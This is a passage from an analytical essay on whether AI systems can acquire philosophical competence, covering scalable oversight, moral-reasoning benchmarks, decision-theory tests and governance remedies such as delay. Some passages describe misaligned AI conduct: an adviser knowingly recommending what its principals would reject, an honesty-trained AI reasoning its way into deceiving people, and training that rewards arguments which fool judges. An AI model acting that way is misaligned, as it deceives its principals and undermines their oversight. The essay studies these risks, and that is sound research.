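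Another reason is that some philosophical skill is useful. The participant who distinguished weak from strong competence expected AI systems to acquire the weak kind because it would help with many tasks and developers could select for it. Developers could give an AI confusing problems whose answers they already knew, and see which training methods worked best. For example, they might simulate a world with its own laws, show the AI a small and puzzling part of it, and check the AI's theories against the rest of it. The participant thought this skill would also help AIs work out how to build safe successors. But the same method can't select directly for skill in population ethics, because nobody knows the answers.

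### The case for optimism

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The blogger estimates a chance of perhaps 60 percent that humanity could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. The blogger also thinks AIs that failed to find those answers would still probably come closer to them than humans do.

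Part of the case for expecting AIs to make philosophical progress is that philosophy needs few experiments, so many AIs could work on Newcomb's problem without waiting for a laboratory. As Bentham's Bulldog recognises, this shows only that any progress could be quick. Advanced AIs could also put some of their enormous intellectual labour into designing better ways to make AIs good at philosophy. That might fail, because judging those designs could require the skill they are supposed to produce.

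The main argument is an analogy with humans. People seem to know many things that they can't verify, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with traces of a false past. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people also know the answers to some difficult philosophical questions. Evolution selected for intelligence and intuitions because they helped people reproduce, not because they helped anyone solve Newcomb's problem, so philosophical ability was a by-product. Developers will aim at clear thinking more directly than evolution did, so AIs should eventually become better at philosophy than people.

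One objection is that people know moral truths only because those truths are facts about their own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would not explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God. And if moral truths depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI should find them easier to discover. That seems right, although nobody could check the AI's prediction of what people would value under those conditions.

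Another objection is that an AI that feels nothing might be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs learn human intuitions from human writing, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs to do moral philosophy. But developers would first have to know which AIs are conscious and whether it is acceptable to create them for this purpose, and both are hard philosophical questions.

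The analogy with evolution is a good reason to think that AIs can reach the level of human philosophers, but human philosophers have not settled population ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that AIs that merely resembled extremely sharp philosophers would probably disagree as much as people do, that most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost, and that better reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. Two advisers could reason perfectly and still recommend different charters if one started from the intuition that every happy life makes the world better, and the other from the intuition that a world of barely satisfying lives is bad however many people live in it.

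### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to actually do it. He expects capability to arrive eventually by default and considers disposition the main challenge. He sees disposition mostly as another case of elicitation, which means getting an AI to use an ability it already has.

If he is right, some apparent philosophical errors are really misalignment. Suppose the adviser knows that the officials would reject the proportional charter after proper reflection, but recommends it anyway because it cares more about something else. The adviser is not trying to do what the officials want, but it has made no mistake in ethics.

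An AI that is trying to help can also make philosophical errors it has the skill to avoid, because it isn't disposed to use that skill. Developers might train an adviser on thousands of ordinary policy questions and reward short, confident answers. The adviser might be capable of an excellent analysis of population ethics but never begin one, because it has learned to answer questions about dividing resources in two paragraphs. A doctor who understands statistics but forgets to apply them to a patient makes the same sort of mistake.

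Carlsmith tentatively suggests that the right disposition may be harder to produce in philosophy than in other fields. There is a fact about whether a new technology is safe, so an AI might learn to reason well about safety in the course of its other training. He suspects that good ethical reasoning is partly peculiar to humans, and if so, an AI is less likely to learn it by accident. He isn't certain that this makes a practical difference, which depends on how much of it is peculiar to humans.

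More reflection does not always make an AI safer. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might think further, decide that other considerations outweigh honesty, and start deceiving people.

### Training without an answer key

The main argument against expecting philosophical competence by default is about feedback loops, processes in which results reveal mistakes soon and clearly enough to correct them.

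1. Developers train an AI by adjusting it towards outputs that score well.
2. In mathematics, programming and much of science, they can base the score on a proof, a test or an experiment.
3. Philosophy has no such checks, so the score has to come from a judge, whether human or AI.
4. Judges sometimes approve of bad arguments, including arguments that contain no mistake they could recognise.
5. The more thoroughly training searches for high scores, the more of these arguments it will find.
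6. No later event reveals the mistakes, so the AI may become more persuasive without becoming more often right.

An invented example shows how much depends on the fifth step. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 arguments about population ethics, of which 10 are sound, and expert judges approve 90 percent of the sound arguments and 5 percent of the unsound ones. They will approve about 9 sound arguments and 50 unsound ones, so training on their verdicts would mostly reward unsound arguments. If 500 of the arguments were sound, the same judges would approve 450 sound arguments and 25 unsound ones. The judges are equally good in both cases, so whether training helps depends on how good the AI already is at philosophy and how hard it searches for weaknesses in the judges. The two sides disagree about whether an AI acquires a lot of philosophical skill from its general training, and the argument from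 feedback is weaker if it does.

Dai illustrated the argument in January 2024 with *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* He had been experimenting with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which made beautiful landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers. Hands were difficult because they take many poses, each picture shows only part of a hand, and most of the hands in the training images were tiny and blurred. Dai still did not consider the problem fundamentally hard, because anyone can recognise a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can take more photographs.

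Philosophy seemed to him to have many of the same difficulties but none of these advantages. Good examples are scarce and make up a small part of the training data, and a lot of unhelpful writing is also labelled philosophy. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, explain precisely what makes it good, or easily tell whether an AI's attempts are improving.

AI systems have since become much better at drawing hands, as Dai acknowledged in a later comment. He added that the leading models of the time still couldn't count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The improvement in drawing doesn't count against his argument, because he had predicted that easily obtained feedback would help with hands, but it doesn't support the part about philosophy either.

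One commenter suggested that AI-generated landscapes might be just as wrong as AI-generated hands, and that people notice mistakes in hands more easily. Others doubted this, but it is the more worrying comparison for philosophy. A six-fingered hand is easy to spot, whereas bad philosophy might go unnoticed, like impossible shadows in a landscape.

Carlsmith contrasts ethics with forecasting, where evaluators can grade old predictions. The same contrast holds for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The only way to test an argument that a future AI won't kill everyone is to run the AI, but researchers can study similar arguments about less dangerous systems and see which ones failed.

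### Whether this is just a problem of supervision

A commenter on Dai's post argued that whenever people judge an AI's work, training may reward bad work that looks good, in economic policy as well as philosophy. The commenter thought it made more sense to develop accurate ways of rewarding AIs in general than to concentrate on philosophy.

Dai replied that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. This is a good reason to care more about philosophical error, but it only partly answers the objection. If a general method of supervision also worked for philosophy, developers would need no separate remedy, however serious the risk.

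Philosophy would need separate methods if the general ones depended on something it lacks. Carlsmith hopes to use scalable oversight, a family of techniques for supervising work that people could not evaluate unaided. In one technique, two AIs argue against each other while a human judges. One AI can often settle a disagreement about a computer program by giving an input that makes the program crash. But in a debate about population ethics, an AI whose theory is shown to have an absurd consequence may accept the consequence. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai called public results from scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expected it to face unique difficulties in philosophy. He also doubted that human evaluations would remain safe once a superhuman AI was optimising for them.

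The same commenter on the hands analogy argued that philosophical incompetence, unlike deception, should at least be easy to notice. People would not knowingly give power to AIs that were bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ AIs as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics. This seems right about crude incompetence. But employers can tell that a mathematician is bad when the proofs fail, whereas an AI might sound like an excellent philosopher and still lack an important part of the skill. Officials who found its argument for the proportional charter convincing would take that as evidence of its competence.

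Another reply is that human philosophers also learned without experiments or proofs. Dai granted in 2019 that humans developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, and that AIs might develop it for the same reasons. He thought relying on this was risky, because people would have no good alternative if it turned out to be false, and without a better understanding of philosophy they might not be able to tell whether an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Philosophers also still disagree a lot, so the human record isn't entirely reassuring.

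Shah suggested that philosophy might be easier to automate than technology, because there is a large amount of philosophical writing on the internet, while technological experiments are slow and produce little data. He described this argument as a "just-so story". Dai replied that there was probably at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing, and that even a few experiments provide a check.

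The quality of the text may matter more than the amount. In the discussion of hands, another commenter distinguished data that exists but is hard to collect from data that may not exist because nobody agrees on what would count. Anyone can sort pictures of hands into good and bad, but two qualified philosophers may sort the same arguments about population ethics differently. Carlsmith would especially like examples of philosophical reasoning "in practice", where someone extends a principle to a new case they actually face. Most academic papers don't do this, so even a large body of text may contain few of the examples an adviser most needs to learn from.

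### Two ways to do without an answer key

If developers can't check philosophical answers, they might be able to check something closely related. Bentham's Bulldog discusses two proposals for doing this.

One approach is an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise philosophy that is better than anything they could write, so human philosophers could grade AIs' work and help train AIs slightly better at philosophy than they are. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

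Small biases in grading could grow from one generation of AIs to the next. Suppose the human graders slightly prefer theories with a single simple principle. "Maximise total wellbeing" is such a theory, so AIs that favour it score a little better, and they then grade their successors with a stronger version of that preference. After ten generations, every grader might endorse the proportional charter because of the original human graders' taste. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting the answers they converge on. This would help if the lines had different biases, but they might have inherited the same ones from human writing.

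In a 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed its researcher Fin Moorhouse's doubts that AIs can evaluate successive generations as well as this plan requires. It also discussed the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. The abolition of slavery would once have seemed weird to many people, but graders who approved of every weird conclusion would be no better.

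The other proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that advanced AI could extend expert knowledge to subjects now left to subjective judgement, including philosophy. He would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simpler theories. Developers would compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems and forecasts, then put the philosophical questions to the AIs whose approach did best.

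This is an ingenious way to borrow feedback from other fields, and it should eliminate AIs that reason badly in general. However, it can't choose between approaches that differ only on questions nobody can check. Two AIs could forecast wars, harvests and elections equally well but disagree about the intuition that a trillion modest lives are worse than ten billion excellent ones. If the first trusted the intuition and the second dismissed it as a failure to grasp large numbers, their charters would differ despite their equal scores. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that morality may require the right starting intuitions, but hopes that a superintelligence would lack some familiar biases, such as the difficulty people have imagining very large numbers. Whether this would favour the second AI depends on whether the intuition really is a bias.

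### When the skill arrives

Carlsmith is optimistic that philosophical skill will come with general capability, but he thinks it may come too late. Even if superintelligent AIs turn out to be superb philosophers, that won't help the officials if they sign the charter ten years earlier. People may need philosophical skill from the earlier systems they use for safety research, and he thinks it might be difficult to develop so soon, especially if it takes specialised training data and a lot of detailed work.

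His plan to postpone the more sensitive philosophical questions therefore depends on what the earlier AIs can do. He thinks that, if they don't go rogue, they can help with work that doesn't require their concepts to match human ones exactly, in which he includes experimental research on alignment and, more controversially, much conceptual research.

Dai asked what would happen if AIs became more competent than humans in most areas while their philosophy lagged behind or was distorted. It seemed to him that by then it would be too late to stop. He later noticed a narrow way out, which is that the AIs might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what this implies for strategy. He thought they would probably lack this awareness too, but that it might be easier to teach than philosophy itself. That is plausible, because an AI adviser needs much less skill to see that population ethics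 is unsolved than to solve it. Even then, the officials it advises would have to listen when it told them to wait.

In another exchange, Dai worried more generally that AI, including aligned AI, would be "much better at creating new philosophical problems" than at solving them. New technology lets people make new irreversible mistakes, such as locking in their present values, giving away too much in a negotiation, or causing suffering in minds that run on computers. Humans have already created such problems with nuclear weapons, farmed animals and AI itself, and asking intelligent, honest people for the answers has not solved them.

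The other participant thought the answers might be fairly objective and easy for clever AIs to see. If so, people would only need to build honest AIs, proceed cautiously and ask the right questions. Dai replied that nobody could be confident of this today. He also said his specific arguments for expecting AIs to be bad at philosophy were not very strong, and that he relied mostly on a general presumption that people should worry until they have good reason not to. That presumption is a sensible reason to research the problem, but it is little help in estimating how likely the bad outcome is.

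### Whether AI would widen the gap

Shah had once agreed with Dai that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. While discussing Dai's 2019 post, he realised that he had confused this with the claim that technology will advance faster than philosophy in a world with AI. That claim may be true, but technology already advances faster than philosophy without AI. To blame AI, one has to show that it will make philosophy fall further behind than it otherwise would.

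Shah saw several reasons to doubt that. He expected that, if advanced AI came soon, developers would produce it by a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, so it would have similar strengths and weaknesses. AIs would then be better at technology than at philosophy by about as much as people are. The gap might even shrink. Animals can make some technological progress but no philosophical progress, which suggests that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

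Dai replied, in part, that customers pay for technical ability, so developers may neglect philosophical ability and produce AIs with a worse balance between the two than humans have. Shah answered that this would merely continue the present situation, since society already spends far more on technology than on philosophy. But the two situations may differ, because a talented engineer still has the philosophical ability humans normally have, however little anyone pays for it, whereas developers may be able to improve an AI's engineering without improving its philosophy.

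Dai also argued that developers can push technical training harder because experiments will show when it has gone wrong. Shah accepted this for AIs that learn directly from data. If AIs have to use something more like human reasoning, he thought the lack of checks was a reason to be pessimistic about philosophy but not to expect technology in particular to benefit.

They also disagreed about whether AI could help with metaphilosophy. Dai expected little help if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, since metaphilosophy is itself philosophy. Shah saw no argument for this. The best he could suggest was that an AI might infer from people's neglect of metaphilosophy that they didn't care about it, which people could correct by saying they did.

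Another commenter on the 2019 post thought that computers might make philosophical problems much easier. The commenter's example was the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between game-playing programs, which had helped people think about cooperation. Someone replied that such examples had only made existing ideas clearer to more people. Clearer ideas would still help the officials if they had to choose a charter.

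The most important factor for the charter is how much philosophy people will have done by the time they can settle space. Suppose that without AI they would build the necessary ships in 100 years. If AI makes both technology and philosophy ten times faster, the ships will be ready in ten years, and philosophers will have done 100 years' worth of work. If AI makes technology ten times faster but philosophy only twice as fast, they will have done 20 years' worth. Shah's doubts, if correct, make the second case less likely. But even in the first case, the officials would have only ten years to absorb a century of philosophy.

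## What tests of current models show

If philosophical skill comes with general capability, models that do well in mathematics and programming should also reason well about philosophy, and newer models should do so better than older ones. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* describes informal tests of some of the best models of 2024. The models had trouble applying a pattern of argument to subjects where philosophers rarely use it, and when several debated each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces. By 2026, Bentham's Bulldog considered models' answers to philosophical questions better than most undergraduates' but not as good as doctoral students'. This suggests improvement, but the comparison is only between two people's impressions.

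### Moral reasoning and general ability

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) is a more systematic test, with 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI has to decide how to act, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma. The criteria include noticing the relevant considerations and explaining how to weigh them against each other. Each has a weight, from −3 for something that would badly damage an answer to +3 for something essential.

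The team then tested 14 models from 2025 on half the dilemmas. Another model graded their thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. On average, the traces met 81 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 48 percent of those for logical reasoning. (The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages than its table.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done extremely well in mathematics and programming competitions, met 27 percent of the logical criteria. In one dilemma, it failed to see that chess players who rely too much on an AI tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament.

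The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results on four well-known tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one from about −0.35 to 0.67, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

Size didn't predict the scores either. The largest model didn't come first in any of the five model families with several sizes. Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models write down steps that larger ones leave unwritten, and when they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Commercial developers also tend to release only summaries of their models' thinking, so the freely available Qwen models may have done best on most of the criteria partly because their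 full reasoning was available. The study is therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning fails to improve with capability, but better evidence that excellent results in mathematics don't guarantee careful moral reasoning.

The team asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas, to check that the criteria didn't favour one side. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fair test of reasoning should produce similar scores here, but this also means that an adviser could get the same score for recommending either charter.

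Another 150 dilemmas required the models to reason within a particular moral theory. They scored about 65 percent on average for utilitarianism and 66 for Kant's ethics, but 58 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 for contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested parties. Even an assistant without views of its own might therefore present the utilitarian case for a charter better than the contractarian one, and the officials might mistake its uneven skill for a difference in the strength of the theories.

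MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by a research group that works on AI and moral philosophy, describes a study of 52 models by Ahmad and Takemoto. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger, larger models tended to choose more as people do. But GPT-4 had nearly absolute preferences where people's were moderate. Dale and Saad argue that evolution may have distorted human values. If it has, resembling human choices is a poor measure of philosophical skill.

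### Unfamiliar cases and changed wording

An adviser drafting the charter first has to notice that dividing resources by headcount is a moral choice. Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this ability in two experiments, which MINT considers the most striking evidence in the field. The first used standard dilemmas from published collections, and models generally did better than people without training in ethics. The second used new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Several models did significantly worse than people on these scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at picking out the relevant facts than it had been in the first experiment.

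Standard dilemmas may therefore make the task easier for a model by making the relevant considerations explicit. A question that mentions a trillion modest lives and ten billion excellent ones is plainly about population ethics, but the connection is less obvious in a clause about annual allocations to settlements. The models in these experiments are now well out of date, and newer ones may notice more. A test of whether an adviser would make the mistake in version one of the charter example should use material like the allocations clause.

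Other researchers have also tested how consistent models' judgments are. Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. In MINT, the best models gave the same answer to different versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80 percent of the time. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments of particular cases. The values accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

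Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with samples of Americans and found two biases. The models had a stronger preference than people did for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, which people did not. An adviser with this second bias might say no both when the officials ask whether to adopt the proportional charter and when they ask whether to reject it.

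Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. If so, the problem is closer to what Carlsmith calls disposition than to a lack of ability, and making the underlying model more capable might not remove it.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and recorded how people's opinions on each one were distributed. The models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed. A model's good record on easy dilemmas is therefore little evidence of what it would do with the charter. Departing from human opinion isn't necessarily an error, though, and on a disputed question it could be an improvement.

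### How well philosophers do

Professional philosophers disagree about most of these matters too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which had nearly 1,800 respondents, about a third favoured each of the three main approaches to ethics, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by the character they express. Sixty-two percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism. On Newcomb's problem, 39 percent would take both boxes and 31 percent only the closed one. A test of philosophical competence therefore can't use expert opinion as its answer key, except on the few questions where nearly all experts agree.

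Philosophers' judgments also depend on how cases are presented. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics the same moral puzzles in different orders. One puzzle was the trolley problem, which asks whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other participants'. The effect didn't shrink when philosophers were asked to pause and consider other ways to describe the case, or when they were experts on the issue they were judging.

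A model that changes its answer when the wording changes is not necessarily worse than a philosopher, but its inconsistency may be more dangerous if many people rely on it. Philosophers who see the same cases in different orders can argue with each other and notice that something is wrong, whereas copies of a model biased towards "no" will all share that bias.

### Knowing a theory and being right

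In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset for testing models on problems like Newcomb's, in which someone has predicted an agent's choice or thinks much like the agent. Experts disagree about what to choose in these problems, but they all accept the answers to the dataset's capability questions, such as what a given theory recommends. Its attitude questions are about which option the model would choose or which argument it finds convincing, and experts disagree about the answers.

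Newcomb's problem itself shows how the two can come apart. The player wins the following amounts.

| Choice | Predictor expected the closed box alone | Predictor expected both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Under evidential decision theory, the player treats each choice as evidence about what the predictor has already done. Taking the closed box alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the player should take the closed box alone. Under causal decision theory, the player counts only what the choice can cause, and the choice can't change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking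 both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the player should take both.

A capability question might test whether a model can work out what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right only 50.04 percent of the time. The expected value is $500,400 for the closed box alone and $500,600 for both boxes, so the answer is to take both. Supporters of evidential and causal decision theory would both mark that answer correct. An attitude question would test what the model itself would do when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. A model could get every capability question right and still choose wrongly here, because working out what each theory implies does not settle which theory to follow.

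Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. When Robert Nozick published it in 1969, he argued that both lines of reasoning seem valid, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) says that neither theory accurately captures the causal structure of the situation. If so, a model could master both theories and still lack the right one. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. A model could do both perfectly and still have no good reason to prefer one theory to another.

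Models' attitudes seem to change as they become more capable. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores tended to favour evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In a later online discussion, people working on the dataset gave the correlation between capability and rejecting causal decision theory as 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 across all developers' models.

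One explanation is that better reasoners see that evidential decision theory is closer to the truth. If so, these models have improved on the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, more of whom would take both boxes than one. Participants in the discussion suggested instead that Anthropic may train its models on more text from online forums where causal decision theory is unpopular, and that other developers may train theirs on the output of Anthropic's. They also suggested that training in which AIs interact with one another might have this effect. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only the closed box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Its usual answer may therefore have been partly a report of what it thought philosophers believe.

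An attitude score can also reflect views other than the one it is meant to measure. Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset with Oesterheld, gave an example in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's evaluation. In one question, a programmer asks her AI assistant to check a program, and the assistant sees that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with causal than evidential decision theory. The model is asked whether the assistant must tell her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as favouring causal decision theory, but someone who favours evidential decision theory might also think the assistant has no duty to mention it. On 33 questions, Opus 4.7 did not side fully with evidential decision theory, and Cooper classed 16 of these as confounded in this way.

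Kundu and colleagues tested how models act, rather than which decision theory they endorse, by having nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. A small GPT model defected even at 100 percent. In its written reasoning, it treated the other player as a separate agent that its choice could not affect, which is consistent with causal decision theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

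Some models cooperated less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini and Claude even responded to similarity scores that were random. If two powers relied on advisers like these to negotiate over territory in space, the outcome could depend on which company's model each used and on the wording of the briefing.

### What blind ratings can measure

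Researchers can also compare philosophical writing by humans and AIs without telling the judges which is which. In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for various choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time.

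These results show that models can write moral advice that ordinary readers respect, but not that the advice is good. We would expect the same results from the sincere but mistaken adviser in version three.

Experts might be harder to impress. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers by humans and an AI. The participants thought the AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning, which works through opposing positions. They at first resisted the technology, then accepted it as a tool, and by the end questioned whether it was capable of genuine philosophical thought. The sample is very small and includes students, and some of these opinions may reflect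 the participants' beliefs about machines more than the answers they read.

Law is a better model for such a study, since many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 typical questions for contracts courses. They then rated answers by AI and by other professors without knowing the source, and generally rated the AI's answers higher. A similar experiment in philosophy would show whether experts respect an AI's reasoning, though experts can also approve of bad arguments.

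The first *AI Philosophy Competition* has invited essays written mainly by AI, which philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. Entrants may guide the AI and choose which essays to submit, so an excellent winning essay would be better evidence of how well AI can do philosophy with a skilled person in charge than of how reliable its advice is in ordinary use.

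### The contrast with mathematics

People can tell that AI has improved at mathematics because they can check the answers. FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a top tier of extremely hard problems. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test between them and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

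Another advantage of mathematics is that mathematicians can prove an answer wrong, which allowed Epoch to address errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems in its update. If 42 percent of the answers in a test of population ethics were wrong, nobody could prove which ones.

Philosophers can still construct tests with reliable answers for parts of their work. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros define philosophical progress as an increase in true beliefs about philosophical questions or in the intermediate steps towards them, such as detecting errors and finding plausible alternatives to a position. Some of these steps are easy to test. An examiner could take a hundred sound arguments, change the meaning of a word halfway through fifty of them, and see which models detect the change. If stronger models were steadily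 better at this, including on subjects with little published discussion, that would be good evidence that part of philosophical skill increases with capability.

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently. To find out why capable models favour evidential decision theory, a developer could train two similar models, one on all the available text and the other on the same text with discussions of Newcomb's problem removed, and then explain the problem to both. If the second model also came to favour the theory as it grew more capable, copying from forums would be a poor explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if both models kept their answers when the examiner changed the wording or told them what philosophers think.

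The nearest philosophical equivalent to FrontierMath might be a test based on the history of philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog mentions logical positivism, which serious philosophers once held and philosophers now plausibly know is false. It held, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if logic or observation can confirm it, and one famous objection is that neither can confirm this claim. Researchers could train models only on texts from before 1930, when the theory was gaining followers, and see whether the models find the objections that later persuaded most philosophers to abandon it. They could repeat this with many other theories and periods. Later philosophers may also have been wrong, but the test would measure something close to philosophical competence, because it would compare a model's answers with what people concluded after decades of further reflection.

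Such a test would be less informative about the charter, because most of the modern debate in population ethics dates only from the 1970s and 1980s. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers plausibly now know that average wellbeing isn't the only thing that matters. A model that worked this out from older texts would have passed a real test, but the officials would still have to choose between the total view and its other rivals.

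## Whether the problem reduces to governance

If no test can show that an adviser is right about population ethics, the officials might still protect themselves by delaying the charter, consulting more people or adopting a charter that expires. Some writers think the whole problem reduces to such choices about how to decide. In their view, once AI does what people want, the remaining questions are who decides, by what procedure and how fast, and political institutions exist to settle those questions.

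### Problems about people and incentives

Shah came close to this view in his 2019 exchange with Dai. He treated the deliberate corruption of people's values as a policy problem, to be solved by finding out who would have an incentive to do it and changing that incentive. He asked what a technical solution would look like, and whether engineers would have to restrict every AI so that it could never corrupt anyone's values. Several of the other difficulties Dai raised also seemed to him independent of AI. In his view, people who want to be cautious but don't know how would have the same trouble without AI, and with it they would at least have help.

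Another commenter asked Dai whether AI was only making an older problem more urgent. The commenter thought the real source of the problem was that human moral judgment works badly in unfamiliar circumstances, which progress of any kind keeps producing. Dai thought this sounded reasonable, and said he would still be quite concerned about humanity's prospects if AI didn't exist. But he pointed out that AI itself raises some philosophical problems, such as which decision theory its designers should rely on.

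Even if people cause the problem, the remedy need not come from institutions. For example, tired drivers cause crashes, and both better brakes and limits on working hours reduce the damage.

Dickens (2025) reached a related conclusion with a different argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. The post lists eight problems that would remain after someone solved alignment, including moral error, the treatment of AI systems and the rise of malevolent leaders. Dickens argued that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, direct research won't solve these problems in time, since some similar philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years. Solving just one would not be enough. For illustration, if the eight were independent and research had a 50 percent chance of solving each, the chance of solving them all would be about 0.4 percent.

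Dickens therefore preferred a pause in developing the most advanced AI, while doubting that anyone could achieve it. This makes governance the most urgent task, but it doesn't turn the philosophical problems into political ones, because somebody would still have to work on population ethics during the pause. Dickens also worried that people might not use the time well, because most don't care about matters such as the welfare of AI systems.

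### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The most ambitious institutional remedy is the long reflection. It might last thousands or millions of years, an idea Dai took from an interview the philosopher William MacAskill gave to 80,000 Hours. The government in the charter example would not sign anything until people had studied population ethics for as long as they needed. The officials who rushed in version two would have centuries instead of an afternoon, and somebody would probably notice the headcount that nobody examined in version one.

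Waiting might lose little of the future's value. In the comments on his *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano guessed that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of that value, so a thousand years would lose about a millionth. If the wrong charter would waste half of the future's value, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of choosing that charter by more than two in a million.

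But a government with rivals would lose far more than a millionth of what it cared about if it waited a thousand years and a rival did not. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, warns that a country could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing resources in the solar system, where the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

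MacAskill suggests less demanding limits. States could require international approval before anyone claims resources in space, or agree now on rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Under such a treaty, the government could still settle nearby planets, but no single charter could determine how other star systems are used.

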